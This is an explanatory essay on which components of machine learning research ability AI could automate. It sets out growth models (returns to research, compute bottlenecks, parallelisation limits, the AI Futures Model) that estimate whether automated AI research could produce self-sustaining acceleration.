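# The components of AI research ability and which of them could drive self-improvement

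## The steps of machine learning research and how they could form a loop

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Research in the field looks for ways to make these programs more capable, cheaper or more reliable, such as a better network design, cleaner training text or a faster way to run the training. For most of the field's history, people drove every step of this research. That is changing at the companies that build the largest models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its staff now delegate a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress might speed up once and settle at a new pace, or it might keep speeding up. Which happens depends partly on which parts of the research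 the AI systems take over.

A machine learning project draws on five components of research ability. Coding and engineering means writing, debugging and running research software, including the code that trains and evaluates models. Experiment design and execution means designing and running tests that can separate good ideas from bad ones. Interpretation of results means deciding what those tests show. Idea generation means coming up with ideas to test. Research taste is judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

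Researchers exercise research taste during the other steps, so it has no step of its own. It helps to divide it into experimental taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting their results once a problem has been chosen, and problem selection, which is deciding which problems are worth working on.

### One project from start to finish

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, includes full instructions for an example project small enough to follow from start to finish. The example is not part of the test itself. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion. The pool is raw web text in nine languages, including news articles, forum threads, cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages. It contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin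 and 12 million of Zulu. A small language model with about 33.5 million parameters then trains on the selection. Its design and training script are fixed, apart from a few adjustable settings. The score is the model's average error in predicting the next token of clean text it has not seen, with every language counted equally.

Before any of this, Jaffe and Sherburn selected the problems themselves, and they estimate that designing and building each task took 30 hours on average. Nothing inside the project can show whether a problem was worth choosing. A company that set its staff to work on multilingual data would find out only by seeing whether the lessons carried over to a large model.

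The next step is coming up with ideas, which is the job of a "Researcher", either a human expert or an AI model. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but Zulu has less than a quarter of that, so the Researcher might repeat the Zulu pages four or five times or give some of their space to other languages. The text used for scoring is clean and the pool is dirty, so filtering looks promising. The rules allow deleting single lines, so the Researcher could strip the menus from a page and keep the rest. The script reads documents in the order given, which suggests putting the best ones last. Coming up with ideas like these takes reading and thinking but no time on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the training. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their human experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they began. At this stage, nobody knows which of the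 ideas are good.

The first experiment in the specimen is deliberately plain, so that later selections can be compared with it. The Researcher asks for an equal share per language with no filtering, taking whole documents in the order of the pool and repeating the Zulu and Basque documents until their shares are full. The description also lists what the report must contain, including how many times each language's text repeats. People may never notice that an experiment was badly designed. If the Researcher had changed the language shares and added a filter in the same run, the score would have moved, but no one could have told which change was responsible.

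A second AI system, the "Coder", does the engineering and execution. It writes the code that builds the selection, launches the training script, logs progress, checks that the trained model loads, and then runs the scoring program. Feedback on this step is fast because a model that fails to load is obvious at once and scoring in TasteVal typically takes under ten minutes.

Training also takes little compute. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one run of this small network needs roughly 10^17 operations, which takes minutes on the project's single Nvidia H100 GPU. Sophisticated filtering can take far more. Having a 600-million-parameter model read the whole pool once to grade its quality would need about sixty times as many operations. That would use several hours of the total budget of 40 GPU hours, so deciding whether to do it takes experimental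 taste.

The Researcher then reads the report, which by rule contains only numbers and no conclusions. If the error is much higher on Zulu than on German, the cause might be repetition or lower-quality Zulu pages, and it takes another run to find out which. If a new selection beats the old one only slightly, the Researcher has to judge whether the gain is real, perhaps by repeating the run with the documents in a different order to see how much the score varies by chance. The Researcher sees scores on one set of held-out text, but the final score comes from another set that stays hidden. These judgements are therefore not fully tested until the budget runs out, at 40 GPU hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time.

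At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, those 40 GPU hours cost $100. In the test itself, a human expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly for the expert's time. Compute takes a larger share of the cost at a company training large models, where one experiment may occupy many GPUs. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to verify, and they acknowledge that problems at such companies rarely have a clean, quick measure of success. In ordinary research it takes longer to learn whether a judgement was right, and sometimes no clear answer comes.

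### Other ways of dividing the work

Most writers divide research in two. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI and separated engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging, from creating hypotheses and planning. The researchers described engineering as more time-consuming, according to the resulting study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. *TastyBench*, a research update by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, made the split explicit by naming the two parts "engineering" and "non-engineering". Anthropic uses "engineering" for writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and "research" for deciding what experiments to run, interpreting them and working out which ideas to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn call the two parts implementation and research taste.

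Other sources divide the work more finely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage pipeline. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, modelled on the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). The tasks fall into six categories, which a glossary entry by Envisioning, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The table compares these schemes with the five components, placing Epoch AI's categories based on their names.

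| Component | Jaffe and Sherburn | Anthropic | Chan and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and engineering | Implementation | Engineering | Designing experiments | Build |
| Experiment design | Research taste | Research | Designing experiments | Design |
| Experiment execution | Implementation | Research | Running experiments | Run |
| Interpretation of results | Research taste | Research | Analysing results | Analyze |
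| Idea generation | Research taste | Research | Coming up with and prioritising ideas | Decide or Design |
| Problem selection (part of research taste) | Research taste, though the test leaves it out | Research | Coming up with and prioritising ideas | Decide |

The schemes differ most on execution. Anthropic discusses carrying out a well-specified experiment under research, while Jaffe and Sherburn assign it to the Coder. A statement that AI has automated "research" may therefore mean much less in one document than in another. Chan and colleagues place both coding and dataset collection under the design of experiments. On their scheme, much of the nine-language project would count as designing an experiment, although that project studies the choice of data itself. Anthropic classes overseeing a large training run as engineering, but Chan and colleagues describe it in terms of heuristics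 and interventions on the fly, which sounds much like judgement.

TasteVal takes considerable effort to separate research judgment from coding. An AI monitor reads each experiment description before the Coder does and rejects any that dictate low-level code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another monitor checks that the Coder's reports contain no interpretation. People don't normally separate the two roles, and this helps them, because a bug and a bad idea can produce the same disappointing result. One of the researchers Owen interviewed raised this worry about AI agents. If an agent tries a method and it fails, it may be unclear whether the method failed or the agent made a mistake.

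Epoch AI split a task when its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and gave more detail on tasks that need taste, because people disagree about those. It also warns that any task list based on how humans work may mislead. AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research.

### Experiment compute and inference compute

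The worked project uses computing power in two ways. Experiment compute is the computing power used for test runs, here the 40 GPU hours. It excludes the long run that produces a finished model. Inference compute is the computing power used to run AI models, here to generate the AI Researcher's reasoning and the Coder's code. Jaffe and Sherburn cap the experiment compute but let the Researcher generate any number of tokens within the time limit.

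Thinking can replace some experiment compute, because a Researcher that can predict a result by thinking harder doesn't need to use GPU hours to obtain it. But an idea about Zulu web pages must eventually be tested on Zulu web pages. It also matters whether experiments run in sequence or in parallel. When one GPU runs one experiment at a time, each run can build on the last, while a bigger cluster allows more parallel runs in each round but no more rounds.

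Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the two as separate inputs to research, alongside human labour, because a shortage of either could hold back the rest. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

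### How a loop could form

In the nine-language project, the model size and the number of training tokens are fixed, so a better selection of training data produces a better model with the same training compute. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model trained on a clean selection needed only 250 million tokens to match one trained on 500 million tokens of the plain selection, efficiency would have doubled on this measure. If the company then used what it learned to train its next large model, and that model was a better researcher than its predecessor, it could find the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this cycle, in which efficiency gains raise capability and greater capability leads to further efficiency gains, the core feedback loop.

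Any link in the loop can fail. The trick may not work at larger scale, or it may improve the wrong thing. For example, a model that predicts Zulu better is a better product for people who write in Zulu, but it may be no better at designing experiments, in which case the gain doesn't help research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to find new algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to run.

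A one-time speed-up raises the pace of research to a new level, where it stays. For example, if coding takes up 60 per cent of the time on every project and AI halves that time, each project takes 70 per cent as long as before and a laboratory finishes about 1.4 times as many projects a year.

A feedback loop exists if some of the extra research goes into a better coding model, which makes the next round even faster. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement in some way, and AI has done so for a long time. But a feedback loop can die out, as it does when successive gains are 40, 20 and 10 per cent. This happens when each new idea is harder to find than the last or when some slow input becomes a bottleneck.

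Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger condition. It requires AI progress to keep speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant, which means algorithmic efficiency must grow faster the higher it already is. The acceleration may still not last, since the loop can weaken later.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish full automation, which concerns who does the work, from automatability, the point at which AI could make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might reach that point and keep its human staff because of regulation or slow adoption. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a closed loop, which has no human review, from two intermediate arrangements. In the first, a human in the loop reviews each change. In the second, a human on the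 loop audits outcomes while an automatic signal steers the work.

Neither full automation nor self-sustaining acceleration guarantees the other. A fully automated laboratory can still slow down if ideas become scarce faster than its AI researchers improve. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development system, which may still include human researchers, and finds that most of a gain in AI ability can carry over into research productivity as long as people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

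The speed of the loop matters as well as its strength. The same model includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and derives that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The generation time differs between components. Better software tools around an existing model can help its users the same week, but a better training recipe helps only after somebody has trained a new model with it.

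### What "recursive self-improvement" has meant

Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean several of these things. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky meant only a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, not a company using automated researchers. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an online post, similarly distinguishes "hard RSI", in which an AI alters itself and keeps its memories and goals, from "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs.

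People now use "recursive self-improvement" mostly for the easy kind, but they still define it differently. Two people who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* report in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that this point had not yet been reached. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

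The METR authors responded by dropping RSI as a technical term and asking how strong the feedback is. The choice of definition matters a lot to lawmakers. A ban on recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense would stop a programmer at an AI company from using an AI coding tool to build the next model, while a ban in Anthropic's sense would not have forbidden anything Anthropic was doing in June 2026.

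## Growth models: when speeding up one step speeds up AI progress

In a hypothetical 100-day project, researchers spend 50 days coding, 25 days waiting for experiments and 25 days on judgement. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, only twice as fast. If AI makes both coding and judgement ten times faster, the project takes 32.5 days, about 3.1 times as fast. If the better judgement also lets the team skip half of its experiments, and this halves the waiting, the project takes 20 days, 5 times as fast.

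Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the part of a job that stays slow caps the gain from speeding up everything else, so faster coding alone can speed up AI research only so much. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI, where the slow part is whatever is new about the task.

The fivefold gain happens only once. The laboratory goes from three or four projects a year to about 18 and stays there until something shortens a step again. Its progress may increase less than fivefold, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and discover less in later projects. Growth models combine faster research and scarcer ideas in one equation.

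### The Jones model and the loop condition

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. They write A for the level of algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. The speed at which efficiency improves is then:

L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make research go twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, L^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises. Suppose both exponents are 1 and efficiency is growing by 100 per cent a year. Once efficiency has doubled, the same staff can raise it by only 50 per cent a year,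 and the laboratory would have to double its staff to get back to 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

AI changes this by adding the core feedback loop, in which efficiency and capability raise each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in input. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

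For example, suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Efficiency also affects discovery directly, through the exponent 1−β. If β is 0.5, this adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Because the total is below 1, each gain in efficiency brings a less than proportional gain in the speed of discovery, and growth slows down. If the second elasticity were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the total would be 1.05, and growth would keep speeding up with no new staff or chips. At exactly 1, growth would continue at a constant rate.

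Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a product of three terms that somebody could try to measure. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, usually written r, equals λ/β. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it from past growth rates.

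### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and they assume research effort does too, since staff numbers and experiment compute have both grown at about that rate. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), and they assume efficiency has the same effect as compute.

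They found almost no evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 = 1, each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 index points, and the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, so those 4.5 points have to double the effort available.

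Cunningham and colleagues test this by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, which is below the threshold of 0.154. It would mean that research effort doubled every 8 points, while the threshold requires a doubling every 4.5.

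A loop of this strength still speeds up progress. Its three terms multiply to about 0.56, so in the model, the growth from extra people and chips eventually settles at 1/(1−0.56), or about 2.3, times what it would be without the loop. This is a larger version of the one-time gain in the 100-day project.

However, the comparison with the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the growth in efficiency, from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of training and how much of the process each estimate covers. At 10 times a year, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 0.07, below the estimated 0.09. The fourfold figure also comes from staff using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. And an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent change. If research effort doubled over the first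 ten points and doubled again over the last six, the latest figure would be about 0.12 per point. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Estimates of the return to research

The condition would be simpler if AI did all the research. If doubling efficiency let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency, and progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a similar argument that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

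Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the 90 per cent intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last is entirely above 1, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, identifies it as the interval for language models. Tadepalli also lists a study of computer chess with a central value of 0.83.

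Chan and colleagues average the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and work out what these would mean after full automation. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, provided r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times faster, even though researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

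Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but small gains with little. If the supply of compute stopped growing, r would therefore fall below its historical estimate. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, gains in capability matter more than these estimates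 imply.

The estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. Tadepalli therefore looks mainly at the cost of running models that reach a fixed score, pools this with three training-side estimates, and gets an annual efficiency growth rate of 0.92 (in logarithms). Dividing by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, gives a return r of 1.07. The four pooled estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17, so r could easily fall on either side of 1.

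### Growth spurts

The analysis so far treats algorithmic efficiency as one number that AI improves as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case in which AI improves only some algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two necessary computations that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that one to a tenth, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. Even if AI cut it to zero, the total would fall only to 50 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the 100-day project.

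The loop weakens as the improvable computation becomes more efficient, because that computation then makes up less of the total cost. At first it accounts for half the cost, so making it 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold improvement it accounts for only 9 per cent, and a further 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by 0.09 per cent. If the loop worked entirely through this computation and started with a strength of 1.2, its strength would fall to about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The spurt can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, but it then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other computation too.

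Spurts also end when an algorithm reaches its limit. If a kernel, the low-level code that runs on a GPU, already uses half of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new network architectures.

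### Three tests for any component

A loop that runs through one component of research has three links. A better model is better at the component, the better component speeds up research, and the faster research produces a better next model. The strength of the loop is the product of the three, so one weak link is enough to stop it. Each link can be tested, for coding as well as for research taste.

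**Does AI keep improving at the component?** If AI soon reaches a limit on a component, the gain is one-time, even if everything else works. The gain from better judgement is also limited. If nine out of ten experiments in a project test ideas that fail, perfect judgement can save at most nine tenths of the runs, because somebody still has to run the one that succeeds.

As coding gets faster, the slower steps cancel more of the gain from speeding it up further. In the 100-day project, making coding 1 per cent faster shortens the whole by 0.5 per cent at first, but by only 0.09 per cent once coding takes 5 days out of 55. For a loop through coding alone to sustain itself by then, the other two links would have to multiply to 11 or more. Automating coding also makes judgement more valuable, because judgement and the experiments it selects grow from half of the project to 50 days out of 55.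 If better judgement shortened both in proportion, a 1 per cent improvement in judgement would now shorten the project by 0.9 per cent.

One test of a gain is whether it helps build the next model. A cheaper way to run AI models can help within weeks, because a company can use the savings to run more AI researchers. An improvement in the model's Zulu may never help, and a better training method helps only if it works at full scale.

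The growth literature is mainly about three possible slower steps: experiment compute, work that researchers can't do in parallel, and tasks that AI can't yet do.

### Can thinking replace experiment compute?

Suppose AI supplied unlimited research labour while the supply of chips stayed the same. If labour can substitute for compute, because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, research continues to speed up. If the two are complements, so that more of one helps little without more of the other, the pace of research soon reaches a limit. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

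*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives what each case means for the loop. When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still that λ is greater than β. At exactly 1, only labour's share of the research process counts, so the loop is weaker. Below 1, acceleration requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then already produce runaway progress.

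Ho and Whitfill's calculation shows how much the middle case matters. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. If AI doubles labour but compute stays fixed, research effort rises only by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Labour's one-third weight cuts the return to research by a factor of three, from central values of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, which isn't enough for acceleration.

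To find out which case holds, Whitfill and Wu studied how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) combined compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a company responds by shifting its spending strongly towards compute, it must be able to use compute in place of people. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so the two would be good substitutes.

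Another estimate uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, because research may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. These runs have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power has become cheaper. With this input, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

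So the same data lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. There are also only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but keeping it constant makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant too, so the second estimate rests on an input that never varies. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

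Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question whether thinking can substitute for compute. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale. But they already extrapolate from very small models using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. More research could improve these predictions, and thinking would then substitute for compute.

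Even if labour and compute are complements, progress may accelerate a lot before compute limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that a software-driven acceleration could last only until compute holds it back, and that no good estimate exists of how soon this would happen. In Forethought's worked example, labour and compute are mild complements, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes progress at most about 30 times faster. This cap depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.83 in the example. With equal weight on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a cap of only 2 times, and an elasticity of 0.91 gives a cap of about 1,000 times. In the model, a rise to 30 times today's pace is a one-time gain, but it would still be a very large change for the people living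 through it.

### Limits to parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that doubling the number of researchers can't speed up progress by the same proportion regardless of how many there already are, as the standard models assume. A second copy of a discovery is worthless, whereas a factory that makes two identical robots instead of one doubles its output. However many engineers join a robot factory this morning, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be found, built and tested before the next can build on it.

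AI research has steps like these as well. Within a single experiment, some computations can't start until others finish, and extra chips don't shorten that wait. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Researchers must also divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems should find some of this easier than people do, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs instantly. But Trammell points out that copies of one model also share its biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

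Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the growth model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress. If the technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that case, an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out when other inputs stay fixed.

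Nobody has a good estimate of how fast this technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

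Improving research taste could avoid part of this limit, since an AI researcher with better judgement may need fewer rounds of experiments to reach a result. By contrast, more copies of a good coder mostly add work in parallel. Trammell makes the related point that each AI researcher can become more intelligent over time, which speeds up research without adding researchers.

### Tasks that stay with people

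The remaining candidate is the tasks that AI can't do. In what economists call the Baumol effect, a part of the economy that doesn't become more productive takes up a growing share of total cost as the rest gets cheaper. Tadepalli cites earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who stressed that explosive growth requires full automation because rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth if essential tasks lag behind.

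Suppose that, in Tadepalli's model of AI research, AI can do half of all research tasks and its labour is unlimited. If extra work on one task can't make up for less work on another, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining half and total research at most doubles, as in the 100-day project. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is ten times. But laboratories can often do more of the work AI can do and less of the work it can't, for instance by running many quick tests in place of one carefully reasoned one. With a moderate amount of such substitution (an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline), the limits rise to about 6 times and 370 times.

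The reply to the Baumol argument is that the limit on research rises as AI takes over more tasks, so acceleration depends on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. By this estimate, the limit rises 3.45 times as fast as acceleration requires, counting only the part of the trend that comes from better software.

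This condition isn't enough on its own, because AI also has to become more efficient to run. If AI can do more tasks but a company has the same chips and no gain in efficiency, it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work. So in Tadepalli's model an explosion needs both returns to be above 1, and the smaller one, usually efficiency with its return of 1.07, determines the pace. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, and in another 37 per cent only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen.

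The estimate for human-only tasks assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person, which is questionable. Deciding which of two research directions to pursue may take an experienced researcher an hour, so the estimate would count that task as automated long ago. If quick judgements are the last things AI learns to do well, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than time horizons imply. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute. In the model, an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task, whereas superhuman research taste is central to forecasts such as the AI Futures Model.

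Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) identifies three quantities that determine how far AI speeds up any field of research: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tests of AI models mostly measure productivity at particular tasks. Chan and colleagues note that hardly any data exist on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest, and the argument depends on both.

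### Several loops at once

A feedback loop in AI research that is too weak to produce explosive growth alone may do so in combination with other loops in the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help to design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Together, these effects can make growth explosive even with diminishing returns in each sector. Davidson and colleagues found, as Chan and colleagues report, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

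Cunningham and colleagues derive a version for AI in which the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, and the total has to exceed 1. On their calibration the software loop contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.44. In the economic loops, more capable models earn more money, which buys more chips and data.

A loop can also run entirely within software. If a more capable model finds ways to run AI systems more cheaply, the company can afford to run more of them as researchers, including on training methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one and can push the total over the threshold. So a component of research that seems to offer only a modest, one-time saving, such as writing faster code for running models, could contribute to acceleration if the saving is used to improve judgement elsewhere.

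Chan and colleagues observe that better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction, so loops that run through hardware are much slower than loops within software.

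## Models that separate coding from research judgement

Most growth models count research labour as a single quantity, so they treat a better coder and a better judge of experiments alike, as extra researchers. The AI Futures Model represents coding and research judgement separately. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published it in December 2025 and revised it in April and August 2026. The model's developers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, give each uncertain number a range, draw thousands of sets of numbers from those ranges, and count how often each outcome occurs.

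The model simulates one leading AI company, which divides its computing power in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding ability lets the company carry out experiments faster. Research taste, which here includes problem selection, makes each experiment more useful.

### From coding to a better model

The first step calculates the company's coding labour. It splits coding into many tasks of different difficulty. As the company's AI models improve, the share of these tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and AI also becomes cheaper to use for the tasks it already does. Work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another, so early automation brings only modest gains.

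The developers take roughly the square root of coding labour to allow for duplicated work, so 100 times as much labour counts as coding 10 times as fast. They similarly raise experiment compute to the power 0.65, so twice as many chips for experiments count as about 1.57 times as many.

The next step combines the two into experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much experimental work the company gets done:

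X = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute and N is coding labour, both after the adjustments above. The weight α sets how much the result depends on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Its default value of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, which makes labour and compute slight complements.

Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, T. Two companies that run the same number of experiments on the same chips can therefore progress at different speeds if one picks better experiments and learns more from each.

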